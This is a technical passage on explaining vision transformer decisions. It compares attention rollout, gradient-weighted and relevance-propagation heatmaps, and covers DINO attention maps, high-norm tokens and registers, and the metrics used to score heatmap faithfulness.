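Averaging the heads treats them as equally important. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) found that a few specialised heads account for most of the model's performance and that the rest can be pruned. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its weight on patch 1 and 0.1 on patch 2, while a second head does the opposite. Averaging them gives each patch 0.5. But if the matrix that mixes the heads shrinks the second head's output to almost nothing, nearly all the information comes from patch 1.

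The fixed half share for the residual connection is just as arbitrary. It would be right if a token's old contents and the vector that attention adds were equally large, but either can be much larger. If the old contents have length 10 and the added vector has length 1, the old contents make up about 0.9 of the total. The next table repeats the worked example with different shares for the identity matrix.

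| Share of the identity | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 (rollout) | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

With no residual share, patch 2 gets five times as much weight as patch 1, but with a share of 0.9, patch 1 gets two and a half times as much as patch 2. The order flips at a share of 4/9, just below the 0.5 that rollout uses, so which patch looks more important in this example depends on the assumed share.

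Rollout also ignores the value vectors, which Kobayashi and colleagues took into account in BERT by measuring the length

$$\lVert \alpha f(x)\rVert$$

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's value vector after the mixing matrix. In the BERT head with the most variation, the longest f(x) was about 13 times as long as the shortest. The lengths also follow a pattern that the weights miss. Rare words have longer vectors than common ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity, whereas the correlation between attention weight and rarity is only 0.06. BERT evidently plays down common words by shortening their vectors, and a heatmap of weights can't show this.

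To see how this changes rollout, suppose that in layer 1 of the example the vectors f(x) have lengths 5 for the class token, 9 for patch 1 and 1 for patch 2. The class token's weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) give contributions of length 1, 3.6 and 0.4, or shares of (0.2, 0.72, 0.08). Patch 1's weights (0, 0.1, 0.9) become (0, 0.5, 0.5), because the long vector makes up for the small weight. Rollout with these shares in layer 1 gives (0.36, 0.52, 0.12), so the near tie becomes a clear lead for patch 1. A sum of lengths still doesn't show when two long vectors cancel because they point in opposite directions.

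### Feed-forward layers and the class

Rollout has no term for the feed-forward networks. These move nothing between positions, but they can amplify one part of a token and suppress another. In the example, patch 1's token is 55% patch 1 and 45% patch 2 after the first layer. If the feed-forward network reacts only to the part from patch 2, the class token will mostly collect information about patch 2 from patch 1's token, but rollout will still use 0.55 and 0.45. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, copying a teacher's feed-forward layers helped more than copying its attention layers, which suggests that rollout leaves out a large part of the network.

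Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout, like the raw attention weights, also gives the same map whichever class is being explained. It cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, because every number in the product is zero or positive, so contributions that should cancel are added together.

A rollout map can't show when two words push the output in different directions, as an example from Abnar and Zuidema illustrates. Their sentence begins "the article on" and continues with a plural noun, "systems", before the missing verb. The model correctly predicts a singular verb, and rollout gives high weights to both "article" and "systems". Both words may well affect the output, but "systems" should, if anything, favour a plural verb, which would be wrong.

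### Weighting attention by its effect

A common repair multiplies each attention weight by a gradient, which measures how much the score of a chosen class would change if that weight rose slightly. Write g for the gradient of the class score with respect to a head's output, and $v_j$ for the value vector of token j. Since the head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, the gradient for the weight $a_j$ is

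$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}=g\cdot v_j$$

The calculation now includes the value vector and its direction. It also includes everything between the head and the class score, such as the feed-forward networks, because g depends on all of it.

For example, in the picture of sky, bird and branch from the beginning, suppose g is (1, −0.5) for the class "bird" and (−0.5, 1) for the class "tree".

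| Patch | Weight | Value vector | Weight × gradient, "bird" | Weight × gradient, "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.665 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Bird | 0.245 | (4, 0) | 0.98 | −0.49 |
| Branch | 0.090 | (0, 3) | −0.14 | 0.27 |

The sky has two thirds of the attention weight but contributes nothing to the "bird" score. When the class being explained is "tree" instead, the branch becomes the brightest patch and the bird's contribution becomes negative.

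Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, built a simple method on this product. For each layer they multiply weights and gradients entry by entry, set negative results to zero, and average over the heads:

$$\bar{A}=\text{mean}_h\left[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\right], \qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar{A}R$$

R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it to R + ĀR. Since this equals (I + Ā)R, the method is rollout with a better matrix in each layer, one that gives little weight to heads with little effect on the class. Chefer and colleagues also extended the method to models that combine text and images, with a separate relevance matrix for each pairing of the two.

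Two of rollout's weaknesses remain. The identity matrix still represents the residual connection, and its balance with attention is no better justified than before. Gradients tend to make the entries of Ā small, so the identity may now dominate. Multiplying across layers is also harder to justify than in plain rollout. The gradient for an attention weight in layer 3 already includes the effect of layers 4 to 12, so multiplying by those layers' matrices counts that effect twice.

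### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards from the class score and divides it among the inputs. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_j=\sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'}x_{j'}w_{j'i}}\,R_i$$

Here $x_j$ is the activity of a lower neuron and $w_{ji}$ is the weight of its connection to a higher one. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small amounts that bias terms absorb. This property, called conservation, lets us read the finished map as a breakdown of the score.

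This way of propagating relevance has two problems in transformers. The first occurs at residual connections, where the model adds a new vector to the old contents. If an entry is 101 in the old contents and −100 in the new vector, the sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 101 and −100. These parts still add up to 1, but they are far too large. The second problem occurs in attention, where the model multiplies weights by value vectors. Both factors depend on the image, and giving each the full relevance of the product doubles the total.

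Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the relevance at both kinds of step. With their correction, the 101 and −100 become about 0.50 and 0.50. Their 2020 method, Transformer Attribution, uses the resulting relevance of each attention weight in place of the weight itself:

$$\bar{A}=I+\text{mean}_h\left[(\nabla A\odot R)^{+}\right]$$

It then multiplies these matrices across the layers, as rollout does.

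Chefer and colleagues compared their own attribution method with rollout on ImageNet, using ViT-Base. They removed 10% to 90% of each image's pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also measured how well the maps overlapped with outlines of the objects.

| Map | Highest-ranked pixels removed first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines (%) |
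|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Transformer Attribution, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Transformer Attribution, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

Rollout clearly improves on raw attention, but the gradient-weighted map of a single layer beats rollout over twelve layers on two of the three measures. Extending the gradient-weighted map to all layers improves it only slightly, so most of the benefit seems to come from using a better matrix in each layer.

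Later methods changed the propagation rules instead of rescaling the results. Some changed the rule for layer normalisation, which standardises each token's vector. Doubling every entry of a token's vector barely changes the normalised vector, so contributions calculated as input times gradient sum to about zero and the relevance disappears. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) avoids this by treating the scaling factor as a constant when computing the explanation. *RelP* (2025) applies the same rule to language models and calls the problem "relevance collapse".

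*XAI for Transformers* also treats the attention weights as constants, so all relevance flows through the value vectors and none reaches the queries and keys that determined the weights. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the relevance of each product of attention weight and value vector equally between the two factors. It then carries the weight's half back to the queries and keys through a linear approximation of the softmax.

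Suppose an attention weight of 0.25 multiplies a value of 4, and the product, 1, has a relevance of 1. *XAI for Transformers* assigns all of it to the value, while AttnLRP assigns 0.5 to the value and 0.5 to the weight. A patch that makes the class token attend to a bird, without supplying any content, can therefore receive relevance under AttnLRP but not under *XAI for Transformers*. Both rules conserve relevance, so we can't use conservation to decide which is right. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP is more faithful than the alternatives on several language models and on vision transformers.

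According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers didn't redistribute relevance through feed-forward layers. Current versions do, usually by passing relevance straight through the nonlinear step.

### BiCAM and evidence against a class

Chefer and colleagues set negative values to zero, which discards information. In the table for "bird", the branch has a value of −0.14, and setting this to zero would make the branch look irrelevant. Su and Luo (2026) keep the negative values in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. Their method, BiCAM, colours supporting patches red and opposing patches blue. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" shows the elephant in red and the zebra in blue, and the map for "zebra" reverses the colours.

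BiCAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the class token's attention output in each of the last eight of ViT-B/16's 12 layers. It multiplies this gradient by each patch's value vector and then by the patch's attention weight. This is almost the same product of weight and gradient as before, by the formula for g · v. BiCAM then sums the results across heads and layers without clipping or matrix multiplication. A negative value means that slightly more attention to the patch would lower the class score. Su and Luo note that this doesn't mean the score would rise if the patch were missing.

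BiCAM also softens the attention weights by dividing the scores by 2 before the softmax. The weights of 0.665 for sky, 0.245 for bird and 0.090 for branch would become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186.

Su and Luo compared BiCAM with rollout, Transformer Attribution and AG-CAM, another method that combines attention with gradients. They ran the deletion test twice on each image's 196 patches, starting once with the highest-ranked patch and once with the lowest-ranked. The score is the area under the accuracy curve in the second run minus the area in the first, so a higher score is better. Scores were averaged over five random seeds. The test images came from VOC and COCO, which are collections of everyday photographs, and each image contained two classes of object.

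| Images | Rollout | Transformer Attribution | AG-CAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Rollout's score falls on the two-class images, while every other method's score rises. Most of its gap to BiCAM on VOC comes from the run that removes the highest-ranked patches first, where the area under the curve is 0.71 for rollout and 0.47 for BiCAM. Removing the lowest-ranked patches first gives areas of 0.86 and 0.93. The likely reason is that rollout ranks patches of both objects highly, so many early deletions remove patches of the object unrelated to the class being explained.

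Su and Luo, who developed BiCAM, ran this comparison and chose BiCAM's settings on VOC images. They picked the settings that located objects best and don't seem to have tuned them for this score, since stronger softening or using all 12 layers would have raised it slightly, to 0.49 or 0.47. BiCAM's small lead over AG-CAM still needs an independent check. The finding about rollout is more solid, because two methods they had no stake in also beat it by a wide margin. But the ranking depends on the measure. When Su and Luo measured overlap with annotated objects on ImageNet, rollout beat Transformer Attribution by 0.36 to 0.20, the opposite of what Chefer and colleagues found.

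### Adding layers and skipping the early ones

BiCAM's use of sums over later layers follows a wider trend. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) found that several methods fail on vision transformers because they multiply small numbers layer after layer. One of them, ALTI-Rollout, gave almost entirely blank maps on ViT-Base and did worse than a random ranking. The values in plain rollout can't all shrink toward zero like this, because multiplying matrices whose rows sum to 1 gives another such matrix. Its usual fault is that the maps become too even.

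SkipPLUS works with any attribution method. It applies the method from the middle layer to the end of the network, repeats this starting from each later layer, and adds up the maps. Mehri and colleagues tested many combinations on three vision transformers, using photographs and bone X-rays. The best overall was SkipPLUS with DecompX, a method from text research that tracks each token's contribution through the layers. Random patch rankings also did surprisingly well in tests that restored patches to an empty image, because vision transformers often need only a few scattered patches to recognise an object.

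*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) chooses the starting layer automatically. It multiplies attention weights by gradients, sets negative values to zero, and gives more influence to heads with larger gradients. It then adds up the layers from the starting layer that gives the best insertion or deletion score on a validation set.

The published formula uses the gradient of the loss. Increasing a weight that helps the correct class lowers the loss, so the gradient for that weight is negative. Taken literally, with the usual loss for classifiers, the formula would keep the evidence against the class and discard the evidence for it. Elsewhere, Ali and colleagues describe the gradient as sensitivity to the class score, which would avoid the problem.

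FocusViT has the highest reported faithfulness correlation on all five of the paper's datasets, but it scores only between 0.03 and 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Rollout scores between 0 and 0.05, and the paper's version of LRP does worse than rollout on three of the five datasets. Correlations this close to zero are weak evidence for any ranking of the methods. FocusViT also has an advantage because it selects its layers using a faithfulness score, though not the same one used in the final comparison.

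Skipping the early layers also brings back the problem that rollout was meant to solve. BiCAM starts at layer 5, where the tokens have already exchanged information four times. It scores the tokens in these later layers and colours the patches at the same positions, as if each token still represented its original patch. BiCAM's good results in the deletion test suggest that this assumption is often accurate enough. It would fail in the worked example, where nearly half of patch 1's token comes from patch 2 after a single layer.

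### Networks on which rollout cannot run

Rollout needs a class token and softmax weights between all pairs of tokens, so it isn't defined for many newer vision transformers. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring tokens between stages, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a different calculation.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends relevance propagation to transformers that merge tokens. It breaks the attention and merging steps of current designs into four types of operation: linear maps, products of two quantities that both depend on the image, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of tokens. Each type has one rule that conserves relevance. To explain a new network, one labels each part by type and applies the matching rules. For instance, merging four tokens into one is a rearrangement followed by a linear map. A network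 with a different kind of operation, such as a state-space model, would need another rule.

Nishankar and colleagues found that simply applying AttnLRP to five networks of this kind could make the total relevance fall to exactly zero or grow several times over. The heatmaps still located objects well, because a map whose values sum to zero still has a brightest point. A heatmap can therefore look convincing and score well on localisation even when its values no longer add up to the model's output.

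On EfficientViT, the brightest point of HiLRP's map fell on the object in 97% of cases, compared with 55% for competing methods. However, Nishankar and colleagues also report that a fixed blob in the centre of the picture, which ignores the image, gets a nearly perfect score on datasets with large, centred objects. They prefer to check conservation, which requires a map's relevance values to add up to the class score, and to compare the maps with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an image region over many combinations of the other regions. They tested 14 methods on 10 networks and conclude that only HiLRP is valid on every family of vision transformer they covered. This too is the inventors' own benchmark, and HiLRP is designed to satisfy conservation. A map can also conserve relevance without being faithful, for example by dividing the class score equally among all pixels.

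### Is a repaired map still an attention map?

Rollout uses only the network's attention weights, so its result can reasonably be called an attention map, even though no layer computes those values. With gradient weighting, the map instead estimates how much each token adds to a class score through attention, so the sky can have the largest attention weight and still get no colour. BiCAM also softens the attention weights, so the weights in the product are not the ones the model used.

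According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), relevance propagation methods that follow *XAI for Transformers* hold the attention matrix fixed and send relevance only through the value vectors. The attention weights then act as constants in a calculation that covers every layer of the network. HiLRP also works on networks without softmax weights. Its output is a saliency map in the general sense, and calling it an attention map would be misleading.

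The name matters when people cite these methods to defend attention heatmaps. Adding gradients and relevance improved the last layer's score in Chefer and colleagues' test, but that result supports the combined map and gives no extra support to the raw weights. Gradient-weighted maps also have the same weakness as the attention weights they use. If two sets of weights give a head the same output, multiplying them by the same gradients can still produce different heatmaps.

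## Self-supervised attention maps and background artefacts

Some vision transformers produce convincing heatmaps without rollout, gradients or relevance scores. The best-known example is DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. Its last-layer attention often follows an object's outline, even though its training uses no labels. Many later models have messier maps, with bright spots on empty sky or bare walls, and the tokens at those spots often hold little information about the patches they came from.

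### How DINO learns without labels

DINO trains two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. It cuts two large crops and several small ones from each picture and randomly changes their colours and sharpness. The student processes all the crops and the teacher only the large ones. Each network turns the final state of its class token into a probability distribution over 65,536 outputs, none of which stands for a named class. For every crop, the student has to reproduce the teacher's distribution for a different crop of the same picture:

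$$\min_{\theta_s}\sum_{x\in\{x^g_1,\,x^g_2\}}\;\sum_{x'\in V,\;x'\neq x}H\big(P_t(x),P_s(x')\big)$$

V is the set of all crops, $x^g_1$ and $x^g_2$ are the large ones, and H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions match. The teacher has no loss of its own. Its weights follow the student's slowly:

$$\theta_t\leftarrow\lambda\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\theta_s$$

with λ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training. Both networks could cheat by giving the same output for every picture. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs and sharpens its distribution.

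### From attention weights to outlines

Caron and colleagues turn a map into an object mask by adding patches, starting with the largest class-token weights, until the mask holds 60% of the total weight. They then compare the mask with a hand-made outline using the Jaccard similarity, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. If the mask covers 40 patches, the object covers 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 50%. The table gives the average similarity on VOC photographs for a small vision transformer.

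| Training | 16-pixel patches (%) | 8-pixel patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| With labels | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |

The paper's appendix gives the same scores for the larger patches but with masks that keep 80% of the weight, so the exact threshold is unclear. The published pictures show each model's best head, and other heads may give poorer masks.

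Three other ways of training without labels, MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV, also produce the outlines, with scores between 46.3% and 47.8%. DINO still scored 45.1% without the small crops, so matching small crops to large ones can't be the main reason for the outlines.

When an attention map outlines an object well, the class token's query must match the keys of the object's patches better than those of the background, so the weights carry information about where the object is. But this doesn't show that a later decision depends on those patches. To label objects with DINO, someone has to train a classifier on its output, and that classifier might rely on the background.

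Higher classification accuracy also doesn't guarantee better outlines. The small network trained with labels classifies 79.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 77.0% for DINO with a linear classifier on top and 71.4% for BYOL. But BYOL's maps outline objects best, followed by DINO's and then those of the network trained with labels. With 8-pixel patches, the maps of the network trained with labels are barely better than those of an untrained one. That network presumably still uses the objects to name them, perhaps by collecting the information in earlier layers, but its last-layer attention weights don't show this.

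### High-norm tokens

DINOv2, the successor to DINO, learned from 142 million images and gives better features for many tasks, but its attention maps have bright spots in the background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the spots to a few tokens with a very large norm, or vector length. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens have a norm below 100, but 2.37% have a norm above 150, which is about six tokens in a picture of 256 patches. The researchers found similar tokens in DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and in OpenCLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, but not in the original DINO.

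High-norm tokens tend to occur where a patch closely resembles its neighbours, as in a plain background. In the largest DINOv2 model, they emerge around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Darcet and colleagues found them in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. But *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the work and also found them in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, so size alone can't explain them.

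To find out what these tokens contain, both teams trained linear classifiers, called probes, that each take a single token from the largest DINOv2 model as input. One probe predicts the token's original position in the image, and the others classify the whole image.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary token, Darcet (%) | High-norm token, Darcet (%) | Ordinary token, Baxevanakis (%) | High-norm token, Baxevanakis (%) |
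|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7 | 22.8 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | – | – |
| Type of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | – | – |

High-norm tokens are also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network recognises patches that add little information, discards their local content and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image. The probes support the first two claims well, but the third needs more care, because a probe can show that a token contains information without showing whether the network uses it.

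High norms and bright spots in attention maps don't always coincide either. In the large DINOv2 model, one size below the largest, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches with very high attention but ordinary norms. However, they measured norms in the last layer, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model's largest norms drop there. The same tokens might have had unusually high norms one layer earlier.

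### Adding registers

Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input for the networks to use as storage, and retrained the networks from scratch. Registers don't correspond to any patch, and the networks discard them at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but most experiments used four.

The registers took over the role of the high-norm patches. In a DINOv2 model with one register, no high-norm patch tokens remained, and a probe on the register identified 71.1% of aircraft, close to the 73.3% identified from high-norm patches in a model without registers.

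The next table shows how registers affected ImageNet accuracy and object discovery. In object discovery, an algorithm called LOST compares patches to find the main object, and the score is the percentage of images in which it locates the object correctly.

| Model | Accuracy without registers | Accuracy with registers | Discovery without registers | Discovery with registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
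| DeiT-III | 84.7 | 84.7 | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 78.1 | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 84.8 | 35.3 | 55.4 |

Classification barely changed, and Baxevanakis and colleagues also measured small gains, of 0.4 to 0.7 points, across four sizes of DINOv2. Object discovery with LOST improved greatly in two of the models. But LOST compares the patches' keys or values, so this improvement is direct evidence about those vectors and only indirect evidence about the attention weights in a heatmap.

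OpenCLIP is the exception. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to its value vectors, on which they ran LOST. In their example, the spots are visible in the keys and queries but not in the values, so the matrix that produces the values seems to filter out the high-norm part. If so, OpenCLIP's bright spots resemble BERT's separator tokens, which get large attention weights but have very short value vectors.

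### Moving the spots without retraining

Jiang and colleagues found that dealing with these artefacts doesn't require retraining the model, which is expensive for large models. In a 12-layer OpenCLIP model, the high norms appear right after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and fewer than ten of that layer's neurons are consistently very active on the affected patches. The researchers took a small set of such neurons from the layers before the norms rise. For each neuron, they copied its highest activity to a patch of their choice and set its activity to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons didn't have this effect.

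They then added an extra token, initially all zeros, and moved the activity into it. This "test-time register" removes the spots from an already trained model. OpenCLIP's accuracy stayed the same. The discovery score of a large DINOv2 model rose from 32.2 to 53.8, compared with 56.2 for a version trained with registers.

Switching the neurons off lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet performance by about 20%, so the network does need high-norm tokens somewhere. Such a token can matter even if its value vector is short, because it can absorb attention weight. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its weight on a token with the value vector (0, 0) and 0.2 on a bird token with the value vector (4, 0). Its output is (0.8, 0). Without the first token, the softmax gives the bird token all the weight and the output becomes (4, 0), five times as long. Later layers were not trained with such a large contribution from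 this head.

### Cleaner maps or more faithful ones?

The maps with registers are easier to read, which makes them more plausible as explanations, but there is less evidence that they are more faithful. Jiang and colleagues averaged last-layer attention maps over heads, turned them into masks, and compared the masks with outlines of the objects in ImageNet pictures.

| Model | Overlap with outlines (%) | Pixels classified correctly (%) |
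|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2 with trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 |
| DINOv2 with a test-time register | 38.9 | 87.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 |
| OpenCLIP with a test-time register | 40.0 | 74.2 |

Trained registers lowered the overlap and raised the pixel score, while OpenCLIP's test-time register did the reverse. The DINOv2 model with trained registers was trained separately, so registers may not be the only cause of the difference. Even a consistent gain would only show that the maps fit the objects better, which was already DINO's strength.

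A clean map can also leave out much of the attention. Suppose the class token puts 0.6 of its weight on a register, 0.3 on a bird and 0.1 on the background. The register has no position in the image, so the heatmap omits it, and after rescaling the bird appears to get most of the attention. Information that used to pass through a bright spot in the sky now passes through the register, and the map doesn't show which patches supplied it.

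The deletion test would assess faithfulness more directly. A test-time register suits this comparison well because it changes the map greatly but barely changes the network's weights or accuracy.

Registers can introduce distortions of their own. *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer design, marks each patch's position by rotating its query and key vectors. If the registers aren't rotated as well, their similarity to a patch depends partly on where the patch is, which skews the attention. *ViT-5* therefore gives registers a separate rotation, and reports cleaner and more focused maps.

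### Attention sinks in multimodal models

Similar spots appear in models that answer questions about pictures. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into visual tokens, which a language model processes together with the words. A heatmap can show how much weight one word gives to each visual token. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that some irrelevant patches stay bright whatever the word is. In a picture of a table, for instance, the same background patches light up for "knife" and "cup".

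They call these patches visual attention sinks, after the tokens in language models that attract a lot of attention but carry little meaning. In the multimodal model LLaVA-1.5-7B, a sink token has extremely large values in one or both of two fixed entries of its vector. The marker that begins every text has large values in the same two entries, both in LLaVA and in the language model it was built on. The researchers can therefore identify sinks without looking at the attention weights.

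To test whether the sinks matter, Kang and colleagues blocked all attention from the text to them and asked LLaVA whether particular objects were in a picture. Performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens lowered it considerably. A heatmap of this model's attention can therefore be brightest on patches that can be blocked with almost no effect on its answers. Consistent with this, the sinks' weighted value vectors are much shorter than those of other visual tokens.

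This is one experiment on one model, and the researchers point out two weaknesses. Forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. The random tokens also changed from layer to layer, while the sinks stayed largely the same, so the two conditions don't match exactly.

Attention to sinks does have some use. Kang and colleagues also tried moving 60% of the weight on all sinks, including those in the text, to the other visual tokens. Doing this only in heads that seemed to focus on the image raised accuracy on the same kind of question from 84.8% to 85.9%, but when they did it in every head, the model stopped producing answers and scored zero. Some heads evidently rely on sinks to absorb unused weight. Blocking only the visual sinks left the text's opening marker available for this, which may be why it did so little harm.

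Location is a poor way to recognise the sinks. On VOC photographs, 90.5% of them lie in the background, but so do 82.9% of all visual tokens. How the language model selects its sinks is still unknown. The image encoder seems to play a part, because when Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the encoder in another version of LLaVA, this removed spots from the language model's maps. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

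### A patch's position and its token's content

When a high-norm token produces a bright square over the sky, the model probably did not rely on the sky, because the token has lost much of what it held about that patch. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this loss in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and can mistake an object for a word written on it. In a test set of about 1,000 pictures of objects with words written on them, the written word fooled CLIP 50.5% of the time. The researchers then moved the high-norm activity onto the patches with the writing, without changing any pixels, and the rate fell to 7.5%. Covering the writing with a plain colour instead reduced the rate to 7.6%. After the move, the tokens were still at the positions of the writing, but the model could no longer read the word from them.

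Ordinary tokens have a milder version of the problem. In the largest DINOv2 model, the position probe located them with an average error of less than one patch, so they keep much of their local information. But a single ordinary token, chosen at random, was enough to identify the image's class 65.8% of the time.

The relation between a token's norm and its content also depends on the architecture. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that in Swin, which uses window-based attention, high-norm tokens were slightly better than ordinary ones for reconstructing their own pixels. In PVT, which shrinks the grid of patches in stages, a probe correctly predicted the position of every high-norm token, but it could also do so if those tokens always occurred in the same place.

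## How heatmaps are scored, and why the scores disagree

A bright patch doesn't always mean the model relied on that part of the picture, so a heatmap needs checking, usually with the deletion test. Whoever runs the test must decide what to replace the deleted pixels with, how many to delete at a time and which class to track. These decisions can change which heatmap scores best.

### Seven methods on breast MRI

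*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* examined some of these decisions with a model that classifies an MRI scan of a breast as no lesion, benign or malignant. A newer version of DINO processes each two-dimensional slice of the scan, and a second transformer combines the slices into one prediction. The model got 57% of the 116 test scans right. That is a weak result, but a heatmap should be as faithful to a weak model as to a strong one.

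The researchers compared seven heatmap methods. Last-layer attention and rollout use only attention weights. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine attention weights with gradients of the class score. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM do without attention weights. Grad-CAM, which comes from work on convolutional networks, treats each entry of the patch tokens as a separate map of the image. For the k-th map $A^k$ and the score $y^c$ of class c, it computes

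$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c=\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\right)$$

Here $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient over all Z positions, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient.

The next table gives deletion scores (lower is better) for four ways of removing a patch. It omits GMAR, for which the paper gives two different scores with attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445.

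| Heatmap | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

"Black" and "white" are values far outside the range that occurs in the scans. With black patches, every heatmap scores about the same as a random order. All the scores are close to 1/3, roughly what we would expect from a three-class model with no evidence left. A few black patches probably ruin the scan wherever they are.

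Attention masking stops the other tokens from attending to a patch, so it needs no replacement pixels. It separates the methods from a random baseline much more clearly, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* uses it for the remaining experiments. Masking reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but doesn't remove it, since a network trained on whole images has never processed one with missing patches. It also works only on transformers, so it can't be used to compare them with convolutional networks.

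Another remedy is to retrain the model on images with the highest-ranked pixels removed, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar. But retraining produces a different network, which may learn to use evidence that the original ignored.

Rollout and last-layer attention can't use class information, so for a fairer comparison the researchers also made class-free versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over all three classes. The deletion score of gradient attention rollout rose from 0.336 to 0.409, almost the same as plain rollout's 0.413, and Grad-CAM's rose from 0.336 to 0.475. The researchers conclude that part of the gradient methods' advantage comes from class information. However, the class-free versions also used absolute gradients, which mix evidence for a class with evidence against it, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole increase.

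Last-layer attention scored 0.407, about the same as rollout, so multiplying the attention matrices of all layers brought no measurable benefit, at least for this model.

The ranking of the top methods also depends on how much of the curve is counted. Gradient attention rollout ties with Grad-CAM over the whole deletion curve and leads over the first 30% of patches, but Grad-CAM leads on insertion. On scans without a lesion, the two methods produced noticeably different maps despite their similar scores. On malignant scans, most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, yet their scores differed substantially.

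### SaCo and the random heatmap

The deletion test reveals little about low-ranked pixels, because it removes them only after it has removed most of the image. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score called SaCo that tests groups of pixels separately. It sorts the pixels by heatmap value and divides them into equal groups, usually ten. It then replaces one group at a time with the image's average colour and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls.

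SaCo compares every pair of groups. If removing the group with the higher heatmap total lowers the probability at least as much as removing the other, SaCo adds the difference between their totals to a running sum. Otherwise, it subtracts the difference. It then divides the sum by the total of all the differences, giving a score between −1 and 1. Here is an invented example with three groups.

| Group | Heatmap total | Fall in probability when removed |
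|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Group A has a larger effect than B or C, as the heatmap predicts, which adds 0.3 and 0.5. The heatmap ranks B above C by 0.2, but removing C has the larger effect, so SaCo subtracts 0.2:

$$\text{SaCo}=\frac{0.3+0.5-0.2}{0.3+0.5+0.2}=0.6$$

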